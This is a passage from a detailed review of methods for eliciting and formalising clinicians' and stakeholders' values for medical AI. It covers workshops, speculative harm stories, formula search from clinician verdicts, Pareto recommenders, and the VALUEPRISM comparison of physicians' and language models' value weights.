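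The formula also handles some combinations badly. In an earlier pilot, participants recommended medication for a patient with moderate pain, but a doctor if she was not taking her medication. The formula gives that answer only if poor adherence is enough by itself to recommend a doctor, and the app would then send every patient who neglects her medication to a doctor, even one without symptoms. A rule with an "unless" clause would fit the participants' judgment better.

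The results for autonomy are more troubling. The contributors to autonomy included the opportunity to decide and knowledge of the illness, but only therapy adherence made the group's top three. As a result, the app recommends seeing a doctor sooner when a patient does not follow her treatment. The pilot group reasoned, sensibly, that a doctor could find out what was stopping her. But a patient who understands her medication and decides against it is exercising her autonomy, and she would still score badly on adherence. A scenario about such a patient might have led the group to choose a different contributor.

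Participants raised pressure on healthcare in the first workshop but hardly considered it in the second. The specification group refused to let staff shortages limit a patient's care, and its preference for the most cautious advice would lead to more visits. The participants said that shortages were uncommon in COPD care and that their answers might change if shortages became common. The facilitators had not yet tried to get the group to discuss conflicts from the first workshop, so a longer session might have brought the issue back.

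Ziegfeld and colleagues leave open how to turn such results into a mathematical model. Designers could skip that step by giving the values to a language model in ordinary words. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes a workshop in which people planned for medical decisions they might one day be unable to make. Researchers put the participants' goals, choices and trade-offs into a language model's prompt, and the model generated recommendations for the next round. The values affect the system's behaviour immediately, but nobody has specified exactly how the model should weigh them, and a checker can't search the prompt for conflicts as it can search SLEEC rules.

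### Priorities that change with the scenario

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) studied a single value, transparency, at Geneva University Hospitals and found that people's priorities changed with the clinical situation. The researchers held six workshops of about an hour each with health professionals, patients, caregivers, medical students, software developers and administrative staff. Of the 29 people who completed the opening questionnaire, 25 rated AI transparency as important or very important, but 13 had never come across the idea before, so the ratings gave the hospital little guidance on what to build.

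In the first, open-ended workshop, participants wrote on sticky notes what they liked, disliked and wanted to know about AI, then discussed it. In the second, they sorted possible transparency measures that the researchers had taken from a Swiss standard, the EU's AI Act and an American index. The option of having a human review an automated decision came first, with 84% calling it essential.

Participants then considered five scenarios in which AI had progressively more influence on care. For each scenario, they rated from 1 to 10 the minimum transparency they would need on each of 18 measures to accept that use of AI. The table shows the average across all 18 measures and the ratings for two of them, from 27 participants.

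| What the AI system does | All measures | Human review | Explanations adapted to the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a patient's questions | 6.54 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Summarises documents for a clinician | 7.18 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Helps decide who is seen first (triage) | 7.44 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Proposes a diagnosis | 7.68 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Recommends treatment | 7.71 | 8.2 | 8.6 |

The average rises at every step, although the last increase is too small to mean anything. The order of the measures also changes. Human review ties for first place in triage but only for eighth in treatment, while adapted explanations move from fifteenth place to a tie for fourth. A hospital that asked only about triage could therefore end up with the wrong priorities for a treatment tool. The exact positions are uncertain, because individual ratings typically had a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points and everyone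 on the panel had volunteered. The two measures on environmental impact, however, stay close to 4 in every scenario.

Participants gave these ratings after a 20-minute briefing on what AI explanations can and cannot do. Their average ratings for the same scenarios had been almost the same before the briefing. This makes it less likely that they made these demands because they didn't understand the technology, though such a short briefing is a weak test.

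The discussions brought out concerns that the ratings could not express. Participants feared that the document tool would erode clinicians' skills, and that doctors who saw a proposed diagnosis would stick with it. In triage, they would accept the system only with human oversight. They also kept raising data confidentiality and whether patients are informed and give consent, neither of which was on the prepared list. A questionnaire based on that list would have missed both subjects, which the researchers added for the final workshop.

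In that workshop, small groups judged concrete solutions. In 151 evaluations, they accepted a solution without changes 79 times and rejected one twice. One of the rejections was of a proposal to record the AI system's involvement in the patient's care plan. The accepted solutions are close to the design requirements at the bottom of van de Poel's hierarchy. Engineers could build some of them directly, but others, such as a charter for governing AI, depend on the hospital's staff.

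### Stories about harm

Stories may also help people think of harms they would otherwise overlook. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 45 people into three groups of 15. All of them had to describe at least two good and two bad uses of a health AI system. The first group received no story. The second read one story about a benefit and one about a harm, both written by a language model. The third discussed such stories with experts simulated by a language model.

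In the team's sample story, a student is hiding suicidal thoughts behind a smile. A program analyses her face before an online therapy session and rates her risk of depression as low. The therapist trusts the score, skips the questions about suicide and offers advice on time management.

The researchers sorted the harms that participants described into types:

| Group | Harms described | Types of harm | Share in the three commonest types |
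|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 62 | 7 | 79% |
| Story only | 69 | 10 | 61% |
| Story and discussion | 68 | 17 | 43% |

The three commonest types were damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. The totals are similar, so the stories mainly led people to spread their answers over more types. Zhao and colleagues measured this spread with Shannon entropy:

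H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first type, and so on. If k types are equally common, H equals log₂ k. The three groups had entropies of 2.33, 2.93 and 3.70, which correspond to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types.

The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Four of the 17 types in the discussion group are based on only one answer each, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The discussion group also spent longer on the study. The significance tests add little support, because t values in the hundreds from 45 people suggest that the team treated resampled data as new evidence.

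Most participants had a technical background, and the study did not test whether clinicians or patients would respond the same way. Zhao and colleagues also counted types of harm without judging how likely or serious each one was. A longer list of harms is useful early in a project, but somebody has to decide which harms to write rules for.

### Who chooses the story

The choice of story can influence participants' answers. Zhao and colleagues instructed the language model to generate scenarios about unfair or stereotyped predictions and about systems that ignore a person's culture. Both story groups then described harms in which a system overlooks whole social groups, while the group without a story described no such harms. Some participants may have been repeating a theme they had just read. The TNO team similarly built all three of its scenarios around responsibility, though it took that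 theme from its focus group.

Stakeholders can write the stories themselves. *Welzijn.AI* (van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit, 2025) describes a Dutch project that is developing a chatbot to monitor older people's well-being. A geriatrics specialist, a computer scientist and two representatives of family carers wrote stories, and each voted by dividing 100 imaginary dollars among the stories. In the winning story, written by the geriatrics specialist, an elderly woman comes home late from a walk because she was afraid to climb the stairs, and a robot alerts one of her contacts.

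This story was the group's only source for its core values, which were autonomy, privacy, living independently and voluntary use. The list omits companionship, although most of the experts the team interviewed separately had considered reducing loneliness a strength of the system. Companionship might have made the list if the group had used the computer scientist's losing story, in which a robot chats with a man about the sunny weather. No older people voted. When the team consulted 20 older people separately, they ranked empathy first among seven chatbot characteristics.

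The four participants agreed on values but still disagreed on requirements. When they divided another 100 dollars among possible features, the computer scientist gave nothing to an on-off button that carers considered important for autonomy and privacy.

Researchers have tried to reduce their own influence on the stories. *Co-designing for the Triad* (2026) describes a workshop on chronic illness in children, for which two kidney specialists and two patient advisers checked that the story was realistic. A realistic story may still miss the most important values. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) presents a workshop design in which participants first keep a diary of occasions when an AI system failed to act as they wanted, then discuss these as a group. Participants control the material, but the method works only for systems that people already use. For a new system, designers can at least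 write scenarios on several themes. Even in the TNO pilot, where all three scenarios were about responsibility, each one raised new considerations.

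## Deriving a formula from clinicians' verdicts on patient cases

Designers can learn which values matter from stories and workshops, but a program that scores treatments also needs a formula. The discussions with three doctors at Hospital del Mar had produced only the general form of one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore designed a questionnaire that is much less demanding for each clinician and doesn't involve discussing an equation. Clinicians read patient cases and say whether an action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of the four principles. A program then searches for the formula that best reproduces their verdicts.

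A hospital could repeat this with other staff far more easily than it could repeat the discussions. The team hopes to compare formulas from doctors and nurses, from different departments and eventually from different countries.

### From 75 patients to 450 verdicts

The design starts with 75 real patient cases, split equally among five clinicians who already work with the team. The clinicians note which cases might bring principles into conflict, which action would cause the conflict and which of the patient's features matter. The team then varies those features to create about 150 synthetic cases. For example, if a real case concerns a frail woman without family support who might go to intensive care, a synthetic version could change only her family support. If clinicians then judge her case differently, that change is the most likely reason.

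The team concentrates on conflicts because it expects them to reveal the most about each value, and because busy professionals can judge only a limited number of cases. But a formula fitted to hard cases may give odd scores to routine ones. The five clinicians' idea of a conflict also determines which cases everyone else sees.

The plan is to recruit ten doctors and nurses from several departments, who would answer the questionnaire in two phases.

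| | Forecasting phase | Judging phase |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per clinician | 15 | 45 |
| Clinicians per case | 1 | 3 |
| Diagnosis | Shown | Withheld |
| Task | Predict how the action will change the patient's features | Say whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each principle |

The judging phase would produce 450 verdicts on each principle (10 × 45), minus any "don't know" answers. Nobody judges a case they forecast.

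Separating the phases is a good idea because doctors who seem to disagree about values are often disagreeing about facts. One surgeon may oppose an operation because she expects a slow recovery, while a colleague who supports it expects a quick one. In the judging phase, both would see the same predicted outcome, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to concern values. The prediction doesn't need to be right, since the clinicians judge the outcome they are shown.

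The decision to withhold the diagnosis is more debatable. Clinicians need the diagnosis to predict a recovery, but the team, including its doctors, suspects that it doesn't affect whether an action serves a value once the patient's other features are known. This is surprising, since doctors learn to look at the diagnosis whenever they assess a patient, and it could easily be false for some diseases. For example, a patient with tuberculosis who refuses treatment may infect other people, and none of the team's thirteen features records whether a disease is contagious.

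The team hopes cases with a wide range of diagnoses will help check the hypothesis. But clinicians who can't see a diagnosis can't respond to it, so their verdicts would look much the same whether the hypothesis was true or false. Showing the diagnosis to half the clinicians would be a better test.

### Searching for the formula

The program records "promoted" as 1, "not affected" as 0 and "demoted" as −1. It then builds candidate formulas using a grammar, a set of rules under which a formula is either a single term or a term followed by an operator and another formula. The terms are whole numbers and the patient's features before and after the action, and the operators are addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For example, if pain′ is the patient's pain after the action, "pain − pain′" and "pain − pain′ + frailty − frailty′" are both formulas.

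There are far too many formulas to try them all. The team uses an evolutionary search, a type of algorithm that typically keeps the best candidates from one round, changes them slightly and tries again. Each candidate gets a score:

score = fit − λ × complexity

Complexity is the number of operations in the formula, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each operation. The team suggests measuring fit by the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the formula's output and the clinicians' verdicts. A larger error means a worse fit, so a working program has to count the error negatively.

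Suppose clinicians have given 20 verdicts on beneficence, and the program is comparing the two formulas above.

| Change in the patient | Number of verdicts | Verdict | pain − pain′ | pain − pain′ + frailty − frailty′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain falls by 1, frailty stays the same | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pain stays the same, frailty rises by 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Pain falls by 1, frailty rises by 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

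The short formula has one operation and is wrong by one point on 5 of the 20 verdicts, so its mean error is 0.25. The long formula has three operations and is wrong by one point on 2 verdicts, which gives a mean error of 0.10. With λ at 0.1, the scores are:

short: −0.25 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.35

long: −0.10 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.40

The short formula wins when λ is above 0.075, and the long one wins when λ is below it. At λ = 0.05, for example, the short formula scores −0.30 and the long one −0.25. A programmer's choice of λ would therefore decide whether frailty is part of the hospital software's definition of "beneficence", even though the clinicians' verdicts are the same either way. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not give a value for λ. One reasonable way to choose it would be to set aside some of the verdicts and pick the value whose formula predicts them best.

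Some penalty for complexity is necessary. The program has 26 inputs to combine, because each of the 13 features is recorded before and after the action. The team also wants to derive formulas for individual clinicians, who would each supply only 45 verdicts. A long enough formula could match all 45 by chance and then fail on the next patient.

The printed grammar also mistakenly lists the clinician's verdict among the terms a formula may use. The formula "verdict" would then have no error and no operations, so it would get the best possible score, 0. But it would be useless for new patients, who don't have a verdict yet. A working search must exclude the verdict from the inputs and use it only to measure error.

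### What the formulas can and cannot express

The search can handle two problems that the equation from the discussions could not. Its grammar lets the program multiply features, as in "pain × age − pain′ × age", so pain relief can count for more in an older patient. It also lets the program subtract in either order, so nobody has to reverse the index for everyday activities.

The verdicts could also settle a question about autonomy that the discussions left open: whether keeping two norms can make up for breaking the third. With n₁, n₂ and n₃ again 1 for a norm kept and 0 for a norm broken, compare these two formulas:

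sum: n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2

product: 2 × n₁ × n₂ × n₃ − 1

Both formulas give 1 when the staff kept every norm. If the staff pressured a well-informed patient into surgery but did nothing else wrong, the sum gives 0 ("not affected") and the product gives −1 ("demoted"). Most clinicians would probably say that the pressure demoted her autonomy. The product has one more operation, so with λ at 0.1, their verdicts would select it as long as more than a tenth of them were on cases with exactly one broken norm, and the clinicians would not need to see either formula.

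No search can make up for a missing variable, however. The three autonomy variables still do not record whether the doctors did what the patient wanted. The team has no variables for justice, but it asks clinicians for a verdict on it anyway and hopes that their comments on the real cases will suggest some norms for a later study.

Another limitation is the small set of operators. In the table of 20 verdicts, doubling the weight of pain would correct the last row, but it would also give 2 instead of 1 for the thirteen patients in the first row. A "min" operator, which takes the smaller of two numbers, could cap the score at 1 and fit all 20 verdicts. The COPD group's preference for the most cautious advice would need a "max" operator. The team left out both to keep the search manageable and may add them later.

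A more basic problem is that the three verdicts do not record how much an action helped or harmed. Saving a patient's life and easing a mild headache both count as 1. The formula can still produce scores such as 0.4 or 2.7, but the clinicians never specified what the differences between such scores mean.

The formula can also hide disagreement between clinicians. If three judge the same case as "promoted", "not affected" and "demoted" respectively, the output with the smallest mean absolute error is 0, which is also what the formula would give if all three had said "not affected".

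### Recommending treatments without ranking the values

A formula that compares the patient before and after an action can evaluate a treatment only once somebody knows or predicts the outcome. In Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, the team describes a successor that predicts the score directly from the patient's present state and the proposed action. This part of the design is called BAAL. For each value v, it estimates

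expected alignment = E[ alignment with v | patient state s, action a ]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. If an operation has a 90% chance of promoting beneficence (a score of 1) and a 10% chance of demoting it (−1), its expected alignment is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This brings risk into the calculation, which the simple sum of differences left out.

BAAL learns these averages by regression, a statistical method for predicting a number from other information. The team leaves the choice of regression model open, so the result may not be a formula that a clinician could read and criticise. The scores could also be hard to interpret if the training data consist of three-way verdicts. An expected alignment of 0.3 might mean that a treatment often helps but sometimes harms, or that clinicians disagreed about whether it helps. Three-way verdicts also don't record how severe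 a harm is, so a death and a brief side effect could both count as −1.

The second part, BPR (Bioethical Protocol Recommender), uses the scores to compare treatments. To stay true to principlism, the theory behind the four principles, it does not combine the four values into one total. Suppose a patient has three options, and only two values matter:

| Treatment | Beneficence | Non-maleficence |
|---|---|---|
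| Surgery | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Tablets | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Injections | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Tablets score higher than injections on both values, so there is no reason to choose injections, whatever weight someone gives each value. Surgery and tablets are harder to compare because each is better on one value. They form the Pareto front. An option is on the front unless another option scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. BPR would discard the injections and let the clinician choose between surgery and tablets.

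This is a sensible way to remove clearly inferior options, but it can leave unacceptable ones. Suppose a patient has refused surgery, and operating anyway would score −1 on autonomy and 0.9 on beneficence. If no other option reaches 0.9 on beneficence, operating against her will stays on the front. A minimum score for autonomy would exclude it, but the published design has none. With four values, a treatment also has more ways to outscore the others, so BPR may often leave the clinician with a long list.

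BPR can also produce a protocol, a standard set of instructions for treating patients. For every possible patient state, a user chooses one action from the front, and the protocol makes that action obligatory. Being on the front means only that no available alternative is better all round, so an action on it can still score badly on one value. In the example above, surgery is on the front even though its score for non-maleficence is negative. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that such a protocol is aligned with all four values by construction.

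The protocol also moves the hardest decision from the doctor treating the patient, who would make it under principlism, to the person writing the protocol. If the writer chooses surgery over tablets, that choice settles the conflict for every later patient in the same condition.

### Designs without results

Both papers describe the team's plans and report no results. The conclusion to the questionnaire paper uses the past tense, as if the study had taken place, but the paper contains no verdicts or fitted formula. The 2025 paper leaves any analysis of the hospital's own protocols to future work.

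The research is part of VALAWAI, an EU-funded project to develop AI systems that take account of values. According to *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, a progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, initial data collection and focus groups had begun by March 2025 for the project's three areas of application, one of which is medicine. At the end of 2025, the list of publications on CORDIS included the questionnaire design but no paper on its results, and none seems to have appeared since. Later citations can suggest that results exist. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as inferring alignment functions from user studies.

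VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols* does describe how clinicians might use such scores. A planned tool would extend Hospital del Mar's system for choosing how intensively to treat patients near the end of life. Each level of treatment in that system already permits or forbids certain actions, such as resuscitation or a move to intensive care. The tool would also show staff which values a proposed action upholds or violates, and to what degree.

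VALAWAI's *Patient Treatment UI*, a proof of concept with simulated patients, displays this feedback as four bars running from −1 to 1, one for each principle. The developers warn against using it for real care. One of the bars is for justice, although the questionnaire team had no variables for that principle. A doctor who sees a score of 0.8 could easily assume that someone has tested the formula behind it.

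### Logical rules from ethicists' judgments

Researchers had derived ethical rules from judgments about cases well before the Barcelona project. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson developed MedEthEx, an early program that advised on medical dilemmas, and later GenEth, a more general system. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) describe the Andersons' method in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. For specific cases, ethicists judge how far each possible action satisfies or violates certain duties and say which action is preferable. A program then searches for a general principle that accounts for their preferences.

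The program uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover the examples people accepted and exclude the ones they rejected. For the surgery conflict, it might produce a rule that prefers surgery if it is at least two points better on beneficence and at most one point worse on non-maleficence. Such a rule settles the conflict, which BPR leaves to the clinician. But the ethicists had to supply the scores for each duty, whereas the Barcelona questionnaire is meant to measure how such scores depend on the patient's condition. The two methods could be combined, with the questionnaire producing the scores and the program learning how experts weigh them against each other.

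The Andersons based their approach on W. D. Ross, who regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of science. Kim and colleagues doubt that these data are good enough. They cite research in which irrelevant details of a situation changed people's moral intuitions and professional ethicists' intuitions were not very different from anyone else's. They also argue that nobody can check whether experts tend to be right without already knowing the correct principles, and that anyone who knew those could give them to the machine directly.

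This objection has less force against a questionnaire used only to find out what a hospital's staff mean by "harm". A formula that reproduces their verdicts describes their views, and the description can be accurate even if the views are mistaken. The objection becomes serious when BPR uses such scores to make a treatment obligatory, because the hospital then needs a reason to think its clinicians' views are good.

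### Learning how much each value counts

The Barcelona formulas are meant to capture what each value means, but they do not show how much a particular person cares about one value compared with another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn both. They call the meaning of the values their "grounding" and a person's overall ranking of the options a "value system". To learn the grounding, a program uses pairwise comparisons, in which experts say which of two options better serves a particular value. The program then observes an individual's choices and estimates a value weight for each value, a number for how strongly that value counts relative to the others.

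Their example is a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability. The scores are negative because they represent costs in time and fuel.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, the totals are:

city centre: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

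The driver prefers the highway, even though it is slower and efficiency is the more important value. A program given only this choice could not work out that the weight was 2, because the highway comes out ahead whenever efficiency counts less than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability. The program would need more choices to narrow down the weight.

The weights also depend on the units. Recording time in units half as long would double the efficiency scores to −3.6 and −4.2. With the same weights, the city route would total −9.2 and the highway −9.6, so the city route would score higher. Saying that a patient gives autonomy "twice the weight" of beneficence therefore means little without explaining how each value is scored.

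The method can handle sequences of decisions, such as the turns on a journey or, in principle, the steps in a course of treatment. The program scores each step and adds up the scores. The method draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. Many different goals can usually explain the same behaviour, and watching only someone's best choices gives little information about how they would rank the rest. The researchers therefore use direct comparisons to learn what the values mean.

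They tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers on a road network inspired by Shanghai's. They leave it to later studies in real settings to determine whether the method represents human deliberation well enough. The method assumes that people choose rationally according to their values and that a high score on one value can always compensate for a low score on another, so it does not fit a patient who refuses blood transfusions under any circumstances.

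Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that people share roughly the same grounding and differ only in the weights. They admit that this is often untrue, but say that society has largely agreed on what medical values such as autonomy and beneficence mean. Gillon's example of the two women with breast cancer suggests otherwise. The women may care equally about beneficence but disagree about whether a mastectomy would be a benefit. A program that assumed a shared meaning would wrongly record this disagreement as a difference in how much they care about beneficence.

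## Estimating value weights from choices between two treatments

Page (2012), in *The four principles*, measured how much 94 first-year psychology students in Australia valued different ethical principles by asking them directly. The students compared general statements of the four principles, plus confidentiality and truth-telling, two at a time, and rated how strongly they preferred one to the other. From each student's 15 comparisons, Page calculated six value weights that add up to 1. Non-maleficence had the highest average weight, at 0.25, and the others averaged between 0.12 and 0.16.

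The students also read four medical dilemmas and rated how ethical the action in each one was. Their weights barely predicted these ratings. Students' weights for autonomy had a correlation of 0.12 with their ratings of a case about a patient's right to end his own life, and none of the 24 correlations between weights and ratings was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with 94 students a correlation had to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant, and many of the students had compared the principles inconsistently. Still, if abstract weights don't predict judgments about cases, it makes sense to estimate the weights from those judgments instead. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) does this with VALUEPRISM, the most developed instrument of its kind. It consists of 50 medical dilemmas and a statistical method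 for estimating value weights from the choices a doctor or language model makes in them.

### Building a dilemma that forces a choice

Each dilemma gives a short patient case and two recommendations, and the respondent has to choose one. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks is still on a ventilator two days later, with severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, but perhaps with severe disabilities, and it is too early to tell how severe. The doctors can insert a new central line and continue intensive care under constant sedation, or take out the breathing tube and keep her comfortable. Her parents want treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that it has become disproportionate. The law and hospital policy allow both options. The case leaves no time for a trial period or a transfer, so the respondent can't put off the decision to avoid revealing which value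 comes first.

Behind each case is a table that respondents never see. It marks whether each recommendation promotes, violates or does not affect each of the four principles, and the marks count as +1, −1 and 0. Here is a table for an invented case, in which a man in a psychiatric emergency wants to go home:

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: hold him in hospital | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
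| Option 2: discharge him | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Difference | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the marks for holding him minus the marks for discharge, so a negative number favours discharge. Autonomy has a difference of −2 because holding him violates it and discharging him promotes it.

A program rejects any table that breaks one of four constraints:

1. The two options cannot both promote the same value or both violate it.
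2. The case must involve at least two values.
3. The options must conflict. Either each promotes a different value, or each violates a different value, or one promotes a value that the other violates.
4. Neither option can be clearly better. A case fails if one option only promotes values and the other only violates them. It also fails if one option does some of each and the other only violates.

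The psychiatric case satisfies all four constraints. Together, they guarantee at least one positive and one negative difference, so whichever treatment is chosen is worse than the other on at least one value. If holding the man violated no value and discharging him promoted none, holding him would be at least as good on every value, and constraint 3 or 4 would exclude the case.

GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the cases and filled in the tables, starting from dilemmas in the medical ethics literature. It also criticised its own drafts. When the team told it to act on every criticism, it rewrote the cases so heavily that they lost their clinical detail. The team then made the criticism optional.

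Physicians had time to review 110 of the 287 cases that passed the automated checks, and they rejected 60 as unsuitable for measuring values. Some depended more on medical evidence than on values, some stopped being dilemmas once it was clear who had the capacity or authority to decide, and others were contrived. The physicians also edited 24 of the 50 cases they kept, often heavily, and corrected the marks in 18.

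### From choices to weights

VALUEPRISM uses the logistic choice model, a standard tool in economics. The odds of choosing an option are the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is 0 when the two options are equally likely and negative when option 1 is the less likely one. The model assumes that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the differences in the table:

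log-odds of option 1 = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Each d is a difference from the bottom row, each w is the decision-maker's weight for that value, and the order is autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, justice. For a doctor with weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the psychiatric case gives

0.8 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = −0.7

and the chance that she chooses option 1 is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.7), or about 33%. She would hold the man one time in three.

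In a real study, the researchers know the differences and the choices but not the weights, so a program searches for the weights that would make the observed choices most probable.

The model treats whatever the weights cannot predict as random, so the overall size of the weights reflects how predictably the doctor chooses. If all four weights double, the log-odds become −1.4 and the chance of holding the man falls to 20%. Autonomy still counts 1.6 times as much as beneficence, so her priorities are the same, but she follows them more predictably. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of model to medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, and for this reason they report only ratios.

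Chandak and colleagues instead convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%, using a formula called the softmax:

share of autonomy = e^(w₁/T) ÷ (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T) + e^(w₃/T) + e^(w₄/T))

T is the temperature, and lowering it exaggerates the differences between the weights. The team uses T = 0.262. The table shows how large this effect is for the doctor in the example.

| Principle | Weight | Share if T = 1 | Share if T = 0.262 | Share if T = 0.262 and all weights double |
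|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.8 | 34% | 61% | 86% |
| Beneficence | 0.5 | 25% | 19% | 9% |
| Non-maleficence | 0.4 | 23% | 13% | 4% |
| Justice | 0.2 | 19% | 6% | 1% |

To choose the temperature, the team simulated choices by 500 decision-makers whose true shares it knew, estimated their weights from those choices, and picked the temperature that best recovered the true shares. But the simulated decision-makers all had weights that added up to 1, and real people's weights can be much larger. As the last column shows, a more predictable doctor then seems to care far more about autonomy, even though the ratios between her weights are the same. The shares therefore depend on how consistently a person chooses as well as on her priorities.

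An even profile is also ambiguous. A doctor gets 25% for each of the four principles if she gives them all the same weight, but also if she tosses a coin in every case, because then all her weights are 0.

### What the physicians and the language models chose

Twenty-five physicians in the United States, from trainees to retired professors, judged all 50 cases between January and June 2026. The researchers recruited them mainly through academic hospitals and did not pay them for the hour it took. The cases divided the physicians, as intended, and in 24 of the 50 neither option got more than 70% of the votes. Fleiss' kappa, the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.244, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

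The team estimated a profile for each of the 25 physicians, one for their pooled votes, and one for each of twelve language models. The table shows some of these profiles, in percent.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All physicians, pooled votes | 43.7 | 28.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| Physician with the highest share for autonomy | 81.3 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
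| Physician with the lowest share for autonomy | 16.7 | 54.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

The physicians as a group put autonomy first, but their individual profiles are much less certain. The team tested whether four separate weights explained each physician's choices significantly better than a single weight shared by all four principles. The separate weights did so for only 11 of the 25 physicians. The other 14 may also have clear priorities, since 50 choices are often too few to reveal them. Ten of the twelve language models passed the same test, but the test counts a model's ten answers to a case as separate observations even when they are identical, which makes it easier for a model to pass.

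The team queried the twelve models in January 2026, and newer models have since superseded all of them. Each model judged every case ten times, and a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about 80% of the cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. Their answers depended on what the cases said about values. In a separate test of three models, rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9% of answers on average, while reversing their meaning, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23%.

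These models were far more consistent than the panel, but that compares one model answering ten times with 25 people answering once each. No physician answered the same case twice, so an individual physician may be just as consistent as a language model. In a fairer comparison, pairs of physicians agreed on 38% to 82% of the cases, and pairs of language models agreed on 60% to 92%.

GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro had profiles further from the pooled physician profile than 95% of individual physicians did. All four gave autonomy a share below 13%. GPT-5.2, which had written the cases, was the furthest from the physician profile.

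The number of outliers depends on the statistical method, however. When the team estimated all the profiles jointly, the physicians' average share for autonomy rose from 44% to 56%, and eight models each had a more than 85% probability of lying outside the physicians' range. Pooling the votes may have caused part of this gap. When physicians have strong but opposite priorities, their combined votes look like those of one indecisive physician, which shrinks the estimated weights.

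In July 2026, the team repeated the test with a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model recommended a different option from GPT-5.2 in 6 of the 50 cases. Its share for autonomy was 12%, twice that of GPT-5.2, and its profile was just close enough to the pooled profile to fall within the physicians' range. The values on a system's public label would therefore need to be measured again for each version.

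### The specification inside the instrument

The physicians in the survey only had to choose between treatments, but converting their choices into weights requires the table of marks, which is itself a specification written by experts. Like the value semantics that the Barcelona team tried to derive, the table defines what counts as promoting or violating autonomy in each case.

Changing a single mark can greatly change an estimated weight. In the psychiatric case, a reviewer might argue that sending the man home leaves his autonomy as it is rather than promoting it. The difference for autonomy would then be −1 instead of −2, and the doctor's weight for autonomy would have to be 1.6 instead of 0.8 to predict the same 33% chance of holding him. She would appear to care twice as much about autonomy, even though her choices had not changed.

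Chandak and colleagues tested the marks by having eight physicians fill in the tables again without seeing the originals, with two or three physicians on each case. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59% of the marks. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.527, where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure corrects for chance agreement and counts "promotes" against "violates" as a larger disagreement than either against "neutral". In 83% of the disagreements, one physician had chosen "neutral". In the rest, one thought an option promoted a value that the other thought it violated. All eight had helped to write or approve the cases, so outsiders might have agreed less.

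To address this problem, the team ran a sensitivity analysis in which they replaced the original marks wherever a majority of the new ratings disagreed with them, then re-estimated the language models' profiles from the same choices. The order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed largely the same, with 59 of the 66 pairs of models keeping their order (Kendall's tau = 0.788). Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest. The models' own priorities were much less stable. Only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only 2 kept the same order for all four values.

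The team also changed randomly chosen marks to "neutral". Changing 5% of the marks shifted the shares by 2.3 percentage points on average, and changing 30% shifted them by 7.5.

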